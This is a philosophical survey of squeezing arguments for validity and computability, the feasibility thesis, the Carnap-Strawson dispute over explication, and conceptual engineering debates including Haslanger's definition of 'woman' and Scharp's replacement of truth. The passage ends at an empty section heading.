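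Logicians usually make the informal notion of validity exact with set-theoretic models. A model consists of a set of objects and an interpretation of the non-logical words over that set. An inference holds in a model unless its premises are true there and its conclusion false. It is not obvious that holding in every model amounts to validity in the informal sense. Mathematicians make claims about all sets, but standard set theory has no set of all sets, so no model includes everything they are talking about. An inference might therefore hold in every model and still lead from truth to falsehood when its words range over all sets.

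Kreisel's argument rules this out. It has three premises:

1. If a conclusion is provable from some premises in a standard proof system, the inference is valid.
2. If an inference is valid, it holds in every set-theoretic model.
3. If an inference holds in every set-theoretic model, its conclusion is provable from its premises.

Every provable inference is thus valid, every valid inference holds in every model, and every inference that holds in every model is provable. All three groups therefore contain the same inferences. In particular, an inference that holds in every model is provable (premise 3) and so valid (premise 1), even when its words range over all sets.

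Premise 1 requires that the rules of proof never lead from truth to falsehood. Classical logicians accept the rules for this reason, but an intuitionist rejects the classical rule that lets one infer *p* from "not not *p*". Premise 2 requires only that a model in which an argument's premises are true and its conclusion false be a genuine counterexample. Premise 3 is Gödel's completeness theorem, and whether such a theorem holds depends on the language. Second-order logic, which also has quantifiers over properties, has no complete proof system on its standard interpretation, so the same argument does not work there.

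Smith gives a version in which premise 2 assumes even less. He considers only models whose objects are the natural numbers, so a person can accept the premise without believing in the vast infinite sets of set theory. The usual proof of completeness still delivers what premise 3 needs, because it shows how to build a counterexample out of numbers for any inference that is not provable. (If the language has a sign for identity, one must also allow models that contain only some of the numbers. Otherwise "There are at least two things" would count as a logical truth.)

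Exact concepts on either side of a vague one are easy to find. Every man over seven feet is tall, and every tall man is over five feet, but these bounds don't settle whether a man of five feet ten is tall. Kreisel's argument works because, by a theorem, its two exact concepts apply to exactly the same things, so the informal concept between them can have no borderline cases.

### What the squeeze leaves out

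Field presented the argument as showing that the intuitive notion of validity coincides with the technical one. Smith objects that there is no single intuitive notion to squeeze. He asks whether "The cup contains some water, so it contains some H₂O molecules" is valid. If water is necessarily H₂O, the premise cannot be true while the conclusion is false, yet many people would hesitate to call the inference logic. Logicians also disagree about whether a contradiction implies everything. Classical logicians accept that "It is raining and it is not raining" implies that the moon is made of cheese, but relevance logicians reject such inferences because the premise has nothing to do with the conclusion.

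On Smith's account, logicians begin with a jumble of ideas about what follows from what. They refine it into the notion of validity in virtue of form, which is still informal but excludes the inference about water and admits the one about the moon. Kreisel's argument applies only after this refinement. It shows that the refined notion is already precise enough to fix exactly which first-order inferences are valid. Smith points out that Kreisel did not claim more than this, since he explained intuitive validity as truth in all structures before giving his squeezing argument.

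A relevance logician could refine the jumble of informal ideas about validity differently and perhaps squeeze the result between other formal concepts. Bezerra and Venturi (2021), in *Squeezing arguments and the plurality of informal notions*, likewise conclude that such arguments do not capture a unique informal notion of validity, and take this to support a form of logical pluralism. The proof still holds for someone who has adopted the classical notion, but it gives her no reason to adopt it.

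The argument for the Church–Turing thesis can take the same form. A person can compute whatever a Turing machine can by following its table of instructions. Anything a person can compute by rules satisfies generous conditions such as those of Dershowitz and Gurevich, and a Turing machine can compute anything that satisfies those conditions. Smith believes that a squeezing argument works for computability, but again only for the refined notion of a step-by-step symbolic procedure. It is controversial whether the conditions cover every such procedure, and this is harder to judge than whether a false conclusion from true premises refutes an inference.

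### Feasible computation and polynomial time

A function can be computable even if working out its values would take longer than the age of the universe, so computer scientists also want a concept of feasible computation. In 1965 Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds separately suggested that a problem is feasible if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, an idea now called the Cobham–Edmonds thesis. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps on inputs of length *n* never exceeds some fixed polynomial, such as 5*n*³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems solvable in polynomial time.

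P has the advantage of hardly depending on the choice of machine. A Turing machine with several tapes can check whether a word of *n* letters is a palindrome in about *n* steps, whereas a machine with one tape needs about *n*². (The two machines compute the same functions, so the Church–Turing thesis does not cover this difference.) A definition of "feasible" as "solvable in about *n* steps" would therefore depend on the machine. The usual machine models can simulate one another with only a polynomial increase in steps, so they all yield the same class P.

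Combining polynomial-time algorithms in this way also gives a polynomial-time algorithm. If one algorithm takes *n*² steps and at each step runs another that takes *n*³, the total is about *n*⁵, which is still polynomial. With a fixed limit of *n*², a combination of two algorithms within the limit can exceed it. Anyone who thinks that doing a feasible number of feasible tasks is itself feasible has a reason to prefer P to any fixed limit.

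But P fits ordinary judgements badly in some cases. The table compares an algorithm that takes *n*¹⁰⁰ steps, which is polynomial, with one that takes 1.0001ⁿ steps, which is exponential. It leaves out the steps needed to read the input.

| Length of input (*n*) | *n*¹⁰⁰ steps | 1.0001ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10¹⁰⁰ | about 1 |
| 1,000 | 10³⁰⁰ | about 1.1 |
| 100,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰ | about 22,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁶⁰⁰ | about 2.7 × 10⁴³ |

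The polynomial algorithm is impractically slow even for an input of length 10, while the exponential one is quick for an input of length 100,000. The polynomial algorithm becomes faster only when *n* exceeds about 16.6 million, where both need more than 10⁷⁰⁰ steps. So no one would choose the polynomial algorithm for any input longer than a single symbol.

Ladha and colleagues answer that such polynomials almost never arise. Theorists can prove that for every *k* some problems in P need at least *n*ᵏ steps, but they construct these problems specifically to prove this. When people find a polynomial algorithm for a problem they care about, they usually improve it quickly. The first polynomial-time algorithms for factoring polynomials took around *n*⁸ steps, and later ones take around *n*³. Ladha and colleagues acknowledge that this is a claim about the history of algorithms. It defends P in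 Carnap's way, on the grounds that the explicatum works in most of the cases that matter.

Real algorithms can also depart from the thesis. The simplex method for linear programming, the problem of maximizing a quantity within linear constraints, needs exponentially many steps in the worst case but finishes quickly on practical problems. The first polynomial algorithm for linear programming was too slow for practical use. The thesis classifies linear programming correctly, because the problem is in P, but people were already solving it feasibly with an algorithm that is not polynomial.

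Ladha and colleagues then ask whether anyone could argue for P as convincingly as Turing argued for his machines. They repeat Turing's argument for a person who has only a feasible amount of paper and time. This yields a Turing machine that runs for a feasible number of steps, but it doesn't show that a feasible number is polynomial. In their version of Gandy's argument, a Turing machine may need about *f*(*n*)² steps to simulate a device that takes *f*(*n*), so they must also assume that the square of a feasible number of steps is feasible.

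They also adapt an argument by Saul Kripke, who treated computation as a kind of deduction and assumed that every deduction has a counterpart in first-order logic. In the feasible version, a formal theory called PV replaces first-order logic. But the existing arguments that PV captures feasible reasoning already identify "feasible" with "polynomial-time", so using them here would be circular.

Ladha and colleagues conclude that P may be the explicatum of feasible computation but that nobody can currently show that it must be, because a convincing argument would have to settle open problems in mathematics. Suppose the person computing may also toss a coin and may give a wrong answer with probability at most one third. She can make errors much rarer by repeating the computation and taking the majority answer. The corresponding class of problems is BPP, which contains P, and nobody has proved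 whether the two are equal. They argue that showing feasible computation must be P would require determining whether the coin lets her solve more problems, which would settle whether P equals BPP. The same difficulty arises for quantum computers.

One could try to avoid this by stipulating that "feasible" means feasible without coin tosses, so that an argument for P would not extend to BPP. But the stipulation would need a defence, since the concept is meant to mark what people can do in practice, and coin-tossing algorithms were practical for testing whether large numbers are prime long before anyone found a polynomial method without coin tosses. Even with the stipulation, nobody has shown that the limit must be polynomial. Most computer scientists also expect P and BPP to be equal, in which case the choice would not change which problems count as feasible.

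### When a fit can be argued this strongly

The arguments for validity and computability require people to have already refined the informal concept enough to agree on the main idealizations, such as unlimited paper or the classical meaning of "not". People must also agree on two exact conditions, one sufficient for the concept to apply and one necessary. Finally, a theorem must show that everything that meets the necessary condition also meets the sufficient one. Tarski's adequacy conditions for truth and Quine's for ordered pairs helped in a similar way, because people could accept them before seeing any definition.

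Feasibility fails at the last of these. We might agree that a problem is feasible if some algorithm solves it in 10*n* steps, and infeasible if every algorithm needs at least 2ⁿ. But theorists have proved that many problems lie between these limits, so no theorem can close the gap. The idealizations behind computability and validity avoid this difficulty by removing matters of degree. A computation has to end after some finite number of steps, however large, and a single counterexample, however far-fetched, makes an inference invalid. Feasibility depends on how many steps are too many, but each additional step seems harmless, and any exact limit is partly a decision.

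Most informal concepts resemble feasibility in this respect, and many also lack agreed conditions. Hempel's assumptions about confirmation, for example, each looked obvious but together led to an absurdity. Social concepts such as poverty serve several purposes, which may call for different idealizations. With concepts of natural kinds, scientists often want to reverse clear cases, as zoologists did when they stopped classifying whales as fish. A squeezing argument cannot support such a reversal, because its conclusion is that the informal concept and the exact one apply to the same things.

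## Whether replacing a concept changes the subject

When a squeezing argument succeeds, a theorem about the exact concept also answers the question people asked with the informal one. Most explicators have no such argument, and many depart from the old concept on purpose. Suppose someone asks whether all fish have gills, using "fish" in the old sense that includes whales. The answer is no, because whales have no gills. A zoologist who has adopted the concept piscis can truly say that every piscis has gills, but this answers a different question.

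Strawson raised this difficulty for philosophy in a 1963 essay on Carnap. He objected to philosophers offering exact concepts to people puzzled by ordinary ones, and compared this to giving a physiology textbook to a man who sighs that he doesn't understand the human heart. To lay down rules for a scientific concept, he wrote, "is not to solve the typical philosophical problem, but to change the subject". He did not mind scientists replacing everyday concepts for scientific purposes.

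### Strawson's two objections

Strawson's first objection has three premises:

1. People state the philosophical problem with an informal concept.
2. The explicatum is a different concept.
3. Solving a problem about a different concept leaves the original problem unsolved.

It follows that solving a problem about the explicatum leaves the original problem unsolved. Carnap allowed considerable differences between the explicandum and the explicatum, so he could hardly deny premise 2. Most of the dispute therefore concerns premise 3.

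Pinder (2018) reconstructs Strawson's reasons for the third premise in *On Strawson’s Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*. Strawson was thinking of problems where reasoning that looks sound leads to a conclusion that looks unacceptable. To solve such a problem, a philosopher has to find the mistake and explain why it did not look like one. For example, a plate feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Nothing can be both warm and cold, and there is no reason to say that only Jessica or only Luke is wrong. So it seems that the plate is not really warm or cold.

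The puzzle disappears if we replace "warm" and "cold" with "temperature". The plate is at, say, 30 °C, and if Jessica and Luke disagree about that, a thermometer shows who is mistaken. But this does not explain what was wrong with the reasoning about warmth, or why it seemed right. Pinder suggests that people use "warm" both to describe an object and to express how it feels to them, but use "temperature" only to describe it. If the puzzle comes from the way these two uses interact, it cannot arise for a concept that has only one of them.

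Pinder distinguishes full explication, in which a theorist stops using the old concept in the relevant context, from partial explication, in which the theorist adds the new concept and keeps the old one. Strawson's first objection applies only to full explication. After a partial explication, a physicist who has the concept of temperature can still think about warmth, and may think about it more clearly.

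Strawson's second objection concerns explicata that stay close to the ordinary concept. To show that such an explicatum bears on the original problem, the explicator has to say where the two concepts agree and differ, which requires an accurate description of the ordinary concept. Strawson thought that these informal remarks "are just what give life and meaning to the whole enterprise", and that they might solve the problem without the explicatum. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly asks why anyone needs an explicatum if an exact grasp of the explicandum is possible.

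Strawson preferred to describe how people use the concepts they already have. In a 1992 passage that Justus quotes, Strawson compared the philosopher to a grammarian, who works out rules that speakers follow without being able to state them. He allowed that formal concepts can help in this work as objects of comparison, but only in a supporting role.

### Carnap's reply

Carnap accepted the first two premises and denied the third. He argued that a problem stated in ordinary language may be a product of that language. His example was Zeno's paradoxes, which he thought arose from misinterpreting the expressions for motion. In one of them, a person who wants to cross a room must first cross half of it, then half of what remains, and so on without end, so it seems that nobody can reach the other side. In the language of mathematics, which has an exact concept of an infinite sum, 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8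 + … equals 1, and the distances present no difficulty. If a problem existed only because of how people stated it, no original problem remains once they state it better.

Strawson also treated constructed languages as dependent on ordinary language. Carnap answered, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that people grow up with the languages they do by accident and could have grown up with very different ones. Exact ways of speaking also developed gradually, so any sharp line between ordinary and constructed language would be arbitrary. Everyday speakers have since adopted some exact expressions, such as "at 4:30 P.M."

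Carnap compared ordinary language to a pocketknife, which is handy for many jobs but crude. A bacteriologist who needs very thin slices uses a microtome, an instrument made for cutting them, and nobody would accuse her of evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife correctly.

Carnap replies to Strawson that no one would criticize a bacteriologist for using a microtome instead of a pocketknife. Maher (2007), in *Explication Defended*, points out that this is because her problem was never about the pocketknife. Strawson's philosopher is like someone who wants to learn how to use a pocketknife, and a microtome does not help with that. Schroeder and Preston (2019), in *Explication, Description and Enlightenment*, argue that Strawson does not need a sharp line between ordinary and scientific language. A difference of degree is enough, because concepts such as knowledge, truth and justice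 are plainly at the everyday end. They also question the example of Zeno, because it was a philosopher who misread the expressions for motion, while other people went on using them without trouble. Someone can know how to use a concept without being able to give an account of it, so a puzzle about motion does not show that ordinary speakers are confused.

The pocketknife comparison works when someone wants something other than an understanding of the concept, such as a forecast of tomorrow's temperature to plan the day. Carnap's reply only partly resolves a puzzle like Zeno's. The sum shows that infinitely many distances can add up to a finite one, but to explain why the argument seemed convincing, we have to mention the ordinary way of thinking. Perhaps people assume that infinitely many stretches must take infinitely long to cross. The exact concept helps us see that this assumption is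 false, but only if we compare it with what we assumed before.

Pinder describes a case in which even full replacement might solve a puzzle. A vivid dream could be indistinguishable from my present experience, so it seems that I don't know that I'm not dreaming, and hence that I don't know that I'm sitting in an armchair. Suppose we replace knowledge with a "contextualist" concept, on which the standard for knowing something varies with the conversation. Each step of the argument is then valid by the standards of some conversation, but the whole argument is not valid by the standards of any single one. This explains why each step seems right and why the conclusion does not follow. (Pinder does not claim that it settles the problem of scepticism.)

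Suppose we instead replace our concept of knowledge with one on which any true belief formed by a reliable process is knowledge. My belief about the armchair may well qualify, in which case the puzzle does not arise and we learn nothing about why it arose before. Premise 3 is therefore not true of every replacement. Its truth in a given case depends on whether someone can reconstruct the puzzle with the new concept, and Pinder holds that this takes judgement.

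### Maher's defence

Maher agrees with Strawson that proving something about an explicatum does not by itself solve the original problem, but he denies that this makes the proof irrelevant. He therefore accepts premise 3 if it means only that more work remains, and rejects it if it means that the explicator has made no progress.

Suppose someone wants to know whether an ordinary sentence is true, and constructs a counterpart that replaces its ordinary concepts with explicata. Maher thinks this can help in three ways. The person may notice that the original sentence was ambiguous or incomplete. If the explicata match the ordinary concepts well in other cases, there is some reason to expect the two sentences to have the same truth value in this one. The person may also be able to translate a proof about the counterpart back into ordinary terms and check whether it still seems sound.

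He illustrates this with the French philosopher Jean Nicod's claim that a law "All F are G" becomes more probable when we observe something that is both F and G. A black raven, for example, should support the law that all ravens are black. But anyone who tries to define this support in terms of probability soon finds that it depends on what we already know. In a case adapted from the statistician I. J. Good, we know that a million birds live on an island, and two possibilities are equally likely. Either 100 of the birds are ravens, all of them black, or 1,001 are ravens, of which 1,000 are black and one is white. We catch a bird at random, and it is a black raven. Catching one was ten times as likely under the second possibility, so the probability that all the island's ravens are black falls from 1/2 to 1/11.

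Nicod had not specified any background knowledge, so his claim was incomplete. Maher considered the version with no background knowledge, which Hempel thought true and Good thought false. He defined an exact measure of confirmation, which he had argued fits the ordinary concept well in other cases, and proved that the exact counterpart of Nicod's claim is false. He then translated the proof into ordinary terms and found that it still made sense. Informally, Nicod's claim could fail because the law that all F are G is true if there are no Fs, so learning that an F exists removes one way for the law to be true.

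Schroeder and Preston reply that if the explicatum differs considerably from the ordinary concept, a proof about it may depend on the difference and so establish nothing about the original sentence. If it hardly differs, they find it difficult to see how the change could help. At best, the explicatum might lead someone to a direct argument in ordinary terms, which could then be presented without it.

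This dilemma does not arise for Hilbert's question about a procedure for deciding validity. Turing machines differ enough from the informal idea of a procedure that people can prove what no machine can do, and it is hard to see how anyone could have proved this from the informal idea alone. Yet Turing's analysis of a person computing by rote provides a good reason to apply the result to Hilbert's question. An explicatum can therefore be much easier to reason about than the informal concept while still matching it in the respects that matter to the problem.

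Schroeder and Preston's argument is stronger when the ordinary concept gives no answer. They consider a machine that turns one person into two exact copies, and ask whether both are the same person as the original. In their view, the question has no correct answer because people developed the concept of a person for a world without such machines, and this is not a defect in the concept. An explicator could define "same person" so that neither copy qualifies. But even if her definition matched ordinary judgements in every other case, that would not be evidence about this one, because here the ordinary concept gives no answer for the definition to match. Explication can therefore provide Maher's second kind of help when the old concept has an answer that is hard to find, as it presumably does for Nicod's claim, but not when someone has to decide what the answer will be.

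### How well one must understand the old concept

Maher agrees with Strawson that an explicator needs a good understanding of the explicandum. It doesn't follow that she can do without the explicatum. Turing's readers had to understand rule-following well enough to accept the limits he set on a person who computes, but they could do that without knowing whether Hilbert's procedure exists.

An explicator can sometimes even establish that two concepts match without first describing the old one in detail. Schupbach did this for explanatory power, or how well a hypothesis *h* explains some evidence *e*. He used the measure

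[*P*(*h* | *e*) − *P*(*h* | not-*e*)] / [*P*(*h* | *e*) + *P*(*h* | not-*e*)],

which ranges from −1 to 1. Suppose that three quarters of the balls in urn A are black but only one quarter of those in urn B, and that someone draws a black ball from an urn chosen at random. The probability that the urn is A is 3/4 given a black ball and 1/4 given any other, so by this measure "the ball came from A" has an explanatory power of 0.5. "The ball came from B" has −0.5.

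Participants in Schupbach's experiment knew what each urn contained at the start and watched someone draw balls from one of them, but didn't know which one. After each draw, they marked on a line how well each hypothesis about which urn was used explained the results so far. On average, Schupbach's measure came closer to their judgements than any of the rival measures he tested. As Pinder points out, Strawson could answer that any clarification then comes from the experiment rather than the formula. But if comparing the two concepts is part of explication, clarification that comes from the experiment still comes from explication.

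Justus thinks that Carnap and Strawson could have agreed about more than they realized. In 1963 Carnap suggested that clarifying the explicandum might by itself clear up some philosophical confusions. Justus thinks they differed about aims, since conceptual analysis can help describe the concepts people have, whereas explication is a method for improving them. That seems right about much of the exchange, but Strawson's objection remains, because a person may accept an improved concept and still want an answer to the question she asked with the old one.

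### When a revised concept keeps its topic

In recent work on conceptual engineering, Strawson's charge has become a question about topic continuity, or when a revised concept is still about the same subject as the old one. A good account should explain why zoologists who replaced the concept fish with piscis were still talking about fish, if they were, and why someone who began to use "fish" for copper objects would not be.

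Herman Cappelen's book *Fixing Language* (2018) shaped much of this debate, according to *Recent work in the theory of conceptual engineering* (Koch, Löhr and Pinder 2023). Cappelen holds that people can keep talking about the same topic when the extension of their word changes, because topics are more coarse-grained than extensions. On his view, removing whales from the extension of "fish" need not change the topic, as long as the change stays within what he calls the limits of revision. The copper example presumably exceeds those limits. This matches most people's judgements about both cases, but Cappelen has no account of what a topic is, so he cannot explain why one change is acceptable and the other is not.

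Cappelen concludes that after a successful revision, one can truly say "What a fish is has changed". Yet no animal changed when zoologists adopted piscis. Derek Ball, whom Koch and colleagues quote, suspects that all the interesting change is in the language.

Sarah Sawyer agrees with Cappelen that topics can outlast changes of extension, but argues that he needs more than extensions to explain it. In her view, concepts connect words to topics. She, too, uses fish as an example, arguing that the topic stayed the same when the word stopped applying to whales, and that this is why we can call their exclusion a scientific discovery rather than an accidental change in how people speak. But we do not need a stable topic to explain why the change was not accidental, because on Carnap's account zoologists made it deliberately. Sawyer's account has the advantage if we think that an old whaler who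 said "Whales are fish" and a zoologist who denies it contradict each other. For Carnap they do not, because each is right in their own sense of "fish".

### Concepts with several functions

A more informative answer is that a revised concept keeps its topic if it keeps its function. Koch and colleagues associate the idea that concepts have functions with Haslanger, and mention Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp as recent defenders. Haslanger asks what purposes we want a concept to serve and revises it accordingly. For Simion and Kelp, a concept's function is the useful effect that explains why people have kept the concept, much as pumping blood explains why animals have hearts. Amie Thomasson proposes working out what function a concept has served and then asking what function it should serve. Michael Prinzing answers the charge that revision changes the subject by appealing directly to sameness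 of function. The approach resembles Quine's view of explication, on which a substitute only has to do what made the old expression worth keeping.

The functional account handles the simple cases well. Naturalists used the concept of fish to group animals that have a lot in common, and piscis does this better. A concept that applies to copper objects does not group animals at all. The functional account thus explains how the topic can stay the same when whales no longer count as fish, which Cappelen only asserts.

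But people outside natural history also used the word "fish." In 1818 a New York jury had to decide whether a state law requiring the inspection of "fish oil" covered whale oil. A leading naturalist testified that whales are not fish, but the jury decided that the law did cover it. The inspectors needed the word to classify goods, while the naturalist used it to classify animals. Piscis kept the function that "fish" had in natural history but not the one that "fish" had in the oil trade, so the functional account implies both that the topic stayed the same and that it changed.

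The history of the concept does not settle which function counts, because both uses probably help to explain why people kept it. Describing the function more generally, for example as sorting animals, doesn't help, because "bird" does that too. If we describe it more narrowly, as picking out the animals that live in water, then piscis fails to serve it, and so would any revision that excluded whales. Someone has to decide which function counts, and people who rely on a different one may have reason to object.

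One could reply that a concept keeps its topic relative to some functions and not others, which seems the best version of the functional account. It lets us say that zoologists kept the topic for their own purposes, provided they don't claim to have corrected the oil inspectors. It helps less against Strawson. If the puzzle about the plate arises because "warm" serves two functions at once, then "temperature" keeps the topic relative to one of them but still loses the puzzle. Schroeder and Preston notice a similar gap in Maher's defence. Maher requires an explicatum to serve the same purposes as the ordinary concept, but elsewhere says that it replaces the concept only in certain contexts and for certain purposes.

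### Whether continuity matters

Jennifer Nado's work suggests that conceptual engineers need not worry about whether they are changing the subject. In a case that Koch and colleagues quote, she imagines a "God of Semantics" who reveals that no word can ever change its meaning, and that "marriage" has always applied only to a man and a woman. Nado thinks that people who want to classify same-sex couples with other married couples would keep trying to persuade others to do so, because they care about how people classify couples, and the facts about meaning do not affect that.

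Nado's case is about meaning, but the same reasoning applies to topics. Suppose the God of Semantics told zoologists that their revised concept had changed the topic and that "fish" still covered whales. The zoologists would still have good reason to group herring with trout rather than with whales, and every law they had stated about pisces would remain true. At most they would need a different word, such as *piscis*.

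A theorist who announces a new meaning in advance loses even less. In Pinder's example, a football pundit defines "statistician" as a fan who never plays but watches every match and knows all the figures, then claims that former players make better referees than statisticians. Listeners who have heard the definition can follow the argument and won't mistake it for a criticism of people who work with statistics.

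So topic continuity seems unimportant to people who want a concept for a new task and say so. They still have to specify the task, because a concept can be better only for some purpose, and people can then disagree again about which function counts. Topic continuity also doesn't help someone who already has a question. Even if Cappelen or Sawyer is right that piscis preserves the topic of fish, the answer to "Do all fish have gills?" is no in the old sense of the word and yes in the new one. A zoologist who answers yes should add that the word no longer covers whales, or the person who asked will conclude that whales have gills.

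## When to keep, revise or replace a concept

Anyone who proposes a concept has to decide whether it should replace an old one and which word should express it. A zoologist can avoid misleading anyone about whales by leaving the word "fish" alone and calling her new concept "piscis", but then few people outside zoology will learn the new word. Chalmers (2020), in *What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?*, treats the two decisions as separate.

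### New concepts and new words

Chalmers defines conceptual engineering as designing, implementing and evaluating concepts. People implement a concept by using it and, usually, by getting others to use it. Chalmers distinguishes *de novo* engineering, which creates a concept without trying to fix another, from re-engineering, which fixes or replaces an existing concept. One of his examples of *de novo* engineering is Miranda Fricker's concept of epistemic injustice, which covers cases such as listeners disbelieving a witness because of her accent. He counts a replacement as re-engineering even if it is entirely new, like the bridge New York built to replace the old Tappan Zee Bridge.

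Chalmers calls it homonymous engineering when the new concept keeps the old word, and heteronymous engineering when it gets a different one. Adding a prefix is a common way to make a different word that still sounds related. For example, the philosopher Ned Block thought that "consciousness" conflated several concepts, and introduced "access consciousness" for one of them.

Explication always starts from an existing concept, so it is re-engineering, and Chalmers classifies the literature on it that way. It can keep the old word or use a new one. Tarski kept the word "true", while physicists use "temperature" alongside "warm". Carnap's subscripts in "probability₁" and "probability₂" work much like Block's prefix. According to Chalmers, Carnap spoke only of "linguistic engineering", and Richard Creath began calling him a conceptual engineer in 1990.

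Chalmers thinks the choice of word makes no difference in principle to a theory, since a theorist can say the same things with a new word or a redefined old one. In practice, the choice can matter a lot. A legislature could introduce "civil union" for same-sex couples, but the new term would lack the associations and legal roles of "marriage", so reformers who want those roles have good reason to keep the old word. In theoretical work, one word with several meanings often causes confusion, so a new word may be better. A new word also lets a theorist admit that she has changed the subject and argue that the new subject is worth studying.

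### Haslanger's ameliorative analysis

Haslanger (2000), in *Gender and Race*, distinguishes three ways to understand the question "What is gender?" It could be about the concept people already have, the natural or social kind that their words in fact pick out, or the purpose of having the concept and which concept would serve that purpose best. She pursues the third project, which she called "analytical" at the time and later "ameliorative".

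A concept has to do more than help people state truths because, as Haslanger argues, truths are too easy to come by. She could list endless facts about her physical surroundings without producing a theory. (Counting laws fails as a measure of fruitfulness for a similar reason.) To know which truths matter, inquirers have to know what their inquiry is for. Haslanger wanted accounts of gender and race that would be effective tools against injustice. They had to help identify and explain persistent inequalities between males and females, while allowing for differences among females, such as those of race and class.

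She therefore defined "woman" by social position instead of anatomy. Slightly simplified, a person S is a woman if and only if:

1. people regularly observe or imagine S to have bodily features that they take as evidence of a female's role in reproduction;
2. the dominant ideology of S's society marks S, because of these features, as someone who ought to occupy social positions that are in fact subordinate; and
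3. S's satisfying the first two conditions plays a role in S's systematic subordination.

On this definition, a society that ended such subordination would still contain females but no women, and a queen whom nobody subordinates in any respect would not be a woman. These are large departures from ordinary usage, but Haslanger wanted to identify the group whose treatment feminists need to explain, not to capture what people mean by "woman". Such a queen does not belong to that group.

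The main objection to Haslanger's definition is that it excludes some trans women. If the people around a trans woman do not see her as having female bodily features, she fails the first condition, however she lives and whatever she considers herself to be. Jenkins focuses on this problem in *Gender Identity and the Concept of Woman*. Haslanger allows her definition to depart from ordinary usage, but this exclusion conflicts with her own purpose, because feminists who adopted the definition would marginalize some of the people they aim to help. Jenkins proposes two concepts of woman, one based on social class and the other on gender identity, and considers both equally necessary for feminist aims.

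One could reply that Haslanger's concept still helps to explain subordination, even if it does not cover everyone whom feminists should support. But this defense makes it harder to justify calling the concept "woman". With a new technical term, she could offer the same explanations without implying that some trans women are not women. She would lose the political force of "woman", though, which may have been much of the reason for keeping the word.

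Catarina Dutilh Novaes argues that ameliorative analysis and explication have much in common, since both aim to improve ordinary concepts. They differ more in who sets the purpose. Carnap's zoologists already wanted general laws about animals, so he could take that purpose for granted. Haslanger notes that inquirers can often leave their purposes unexamined but need to state them when a debate has broken down and people are talking at cross-purposes. She also requires the purposes to be legitimate, which calls for moral and political argument.

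Haslanger sets two conditions for giving an old word a new meaning. The word must still serve its central functions, such as helping to explain the main phenomena that people used it to describe. The change must also be politically acceptable, given its goals, its likely effects and the values behind it. Carnap's demand that an explicatum serve the same purpose as the concept it replaces resembles the first condition, but he has no criterion like the second. More than one concept may meet both conditions. Jenkins points out that groups with different aims could reach different results from ameliorative inquiries into the same concept. Explicators in the sciences avoid this difficulty only to the extent that scientists share aims with one another.

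### Scharp's replacement of truth

Philosophers may also want to replace a concept because it leads to contradictions. Kevin Scharp, in *Replacing Truth* (2013), argues that truth is such a concept, because people who use it rely on two rules that cannot both hold without exception:

- **In:** from a sentence, infer that the sentence is true.
- **Out:** from the claim that a sentence is true, infer the sentence.

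Let L be the sentence "L is not true". Suppose L is true. Then by Out, L is not true, which contradicts the supposition. So L is not true. But this is what L says, so we have proved L, and by In, L is true. We have proved both that L is true and that it is not.

Tarski kept both rules but defined truth only for languages that do not contain their own word for it. Scharp wanted concepts that people can apply to every sentence of their own language, so he divided the rules between two replacements for truth. *Ascending truth* always obeys In but not always Out, and *descending truth* always obeys Out but not always In.

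To see how this blocks the contradiction, let D be the sentence "D is not descending true". If D were descending true, then by Out it would not be, so D is not descending true. This proves D. To get a contradiction, we would have to infer from D that D is descending true, but that step requires In, which descending truth does not always obey.

Now let A be the sentence "A is not ascending true". If A were not ascending true, then A would hold, and by In, A would be ascending true. So A is ascending true. To get a contradiction, we would have to infer A from this by Out, which ascending truth does not always obey.

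Ascending truth and descending truth coincide for "Snow is white" and almost everything else people say. Scharp calls a sentence "safe" if it is either descending true or not ascending true, and for safe sentences each concept satisfies both rules. He therefore sees no need for people to stop using "true" in conversation. The replacements are for theories that must cover paradoxical sentences, such as a theory of meaning for a whole language. He compares truth with mass, which physicists replaced with two concepts, rest mass and relativistic mass, that hardly differ for slow-moving bodies. Koch and colleagues report that Pinder also interprets Scharp as introducing technical terms for local use.

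One objection is that we can't use either replacement to decide which sentences to assert. Scharp's theory proves D, so he has to assert it, even though the theory also implies that D is not descending true. So a sentence can deserve assertion without being descending true. Being ascending true is not enough either, because A is ascending true but the theory implies that what A says is false. People ordinarily use the single concept of truth to describe what they should assert and deny, and Scharp has divided it into two concepts that cannot do this for every sentence.

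Scharp could answer that no concept can do this for every sentence without contradiction, at least under the usual logic, and that his replacements fail only for unsafe sentences. That is a good reply if the aim is a consistent theory of language. But people with other aims seldom need to reason about sentences like L, so it gives them little reason to replace truth.

### The risk of losing information

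Mona Simion argued in 2018 that people should revise a concept only insofar as the revision brings no epistemic loss, meaning roughly that it doesn't make it harder for them to know things. If it does, its benefits might be the wrong kind of reason for revising the concept. Suppose a town council has promised to end poverty and redefines "poor" so that almost nobody qualifies. The residents may feel better, but officials using the new concept can no longer identify the families who need help. On Simion's view, the residents' comfort does not justify the change.

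Haslanger's definition of "woman" could also cause a loss. Social scientists who adopted it could not report without contradiction that the women of some country were no longer subordinate. They could still report this if they kept the ordinary concept under another name, so the loss comes from giving up the old concept, not from adding the new one.

This supports Chalmers, who favours keeping both concepts in most cases. He points out that even someone who thinks the biological concept of woman is unjust for social purposes may find it useful in medicine. He accepts that some concepts are so inconsistent, imprecise or immoral that people would be better off without them, but he thinks such concepts are rare.

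Simion's limit seems too strict if it forbids every loss of information. Suppose a government stops recording births as "legitimate" or "illegitimate". Historians may later know less about which parents were married, but the government could reasonably decide that sparing children the stigma matters more. A more moderate limit would allow a loss of information only for a serious reason, and would require reformers to check whether people can still get the information another way.

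A revision can also disturb a concept's connections with other concepts and practices. *BERT's Conceptual Cartography* (2024) examined this risk for "planet". The language model BERT represents each occurrence of a word by numbers that depend on the surrounding text. A statistical procedure sorted the occurrences of "planet" into four groups, and a closer look at the contexts identified six uses, including astronomy, saving the planet, human society and exaggeration. The study found these uses closely interwoven and concluded that engineering a single meaning could have far-reaching, unintended consequences.

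The 2006 redefinition of "planet" gives some reason to doubt that a change in one use of a word will spread to its other uses. It changed what astronomers and textbooks say about Pluto, but people still talk about saving the planet and mean Earth. Similar patterns of use give a reformer reason to find out who else uses a word before trying to change its meaning for everyone, but they do not show that the change will spread.

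### Cappelen's doubts about control

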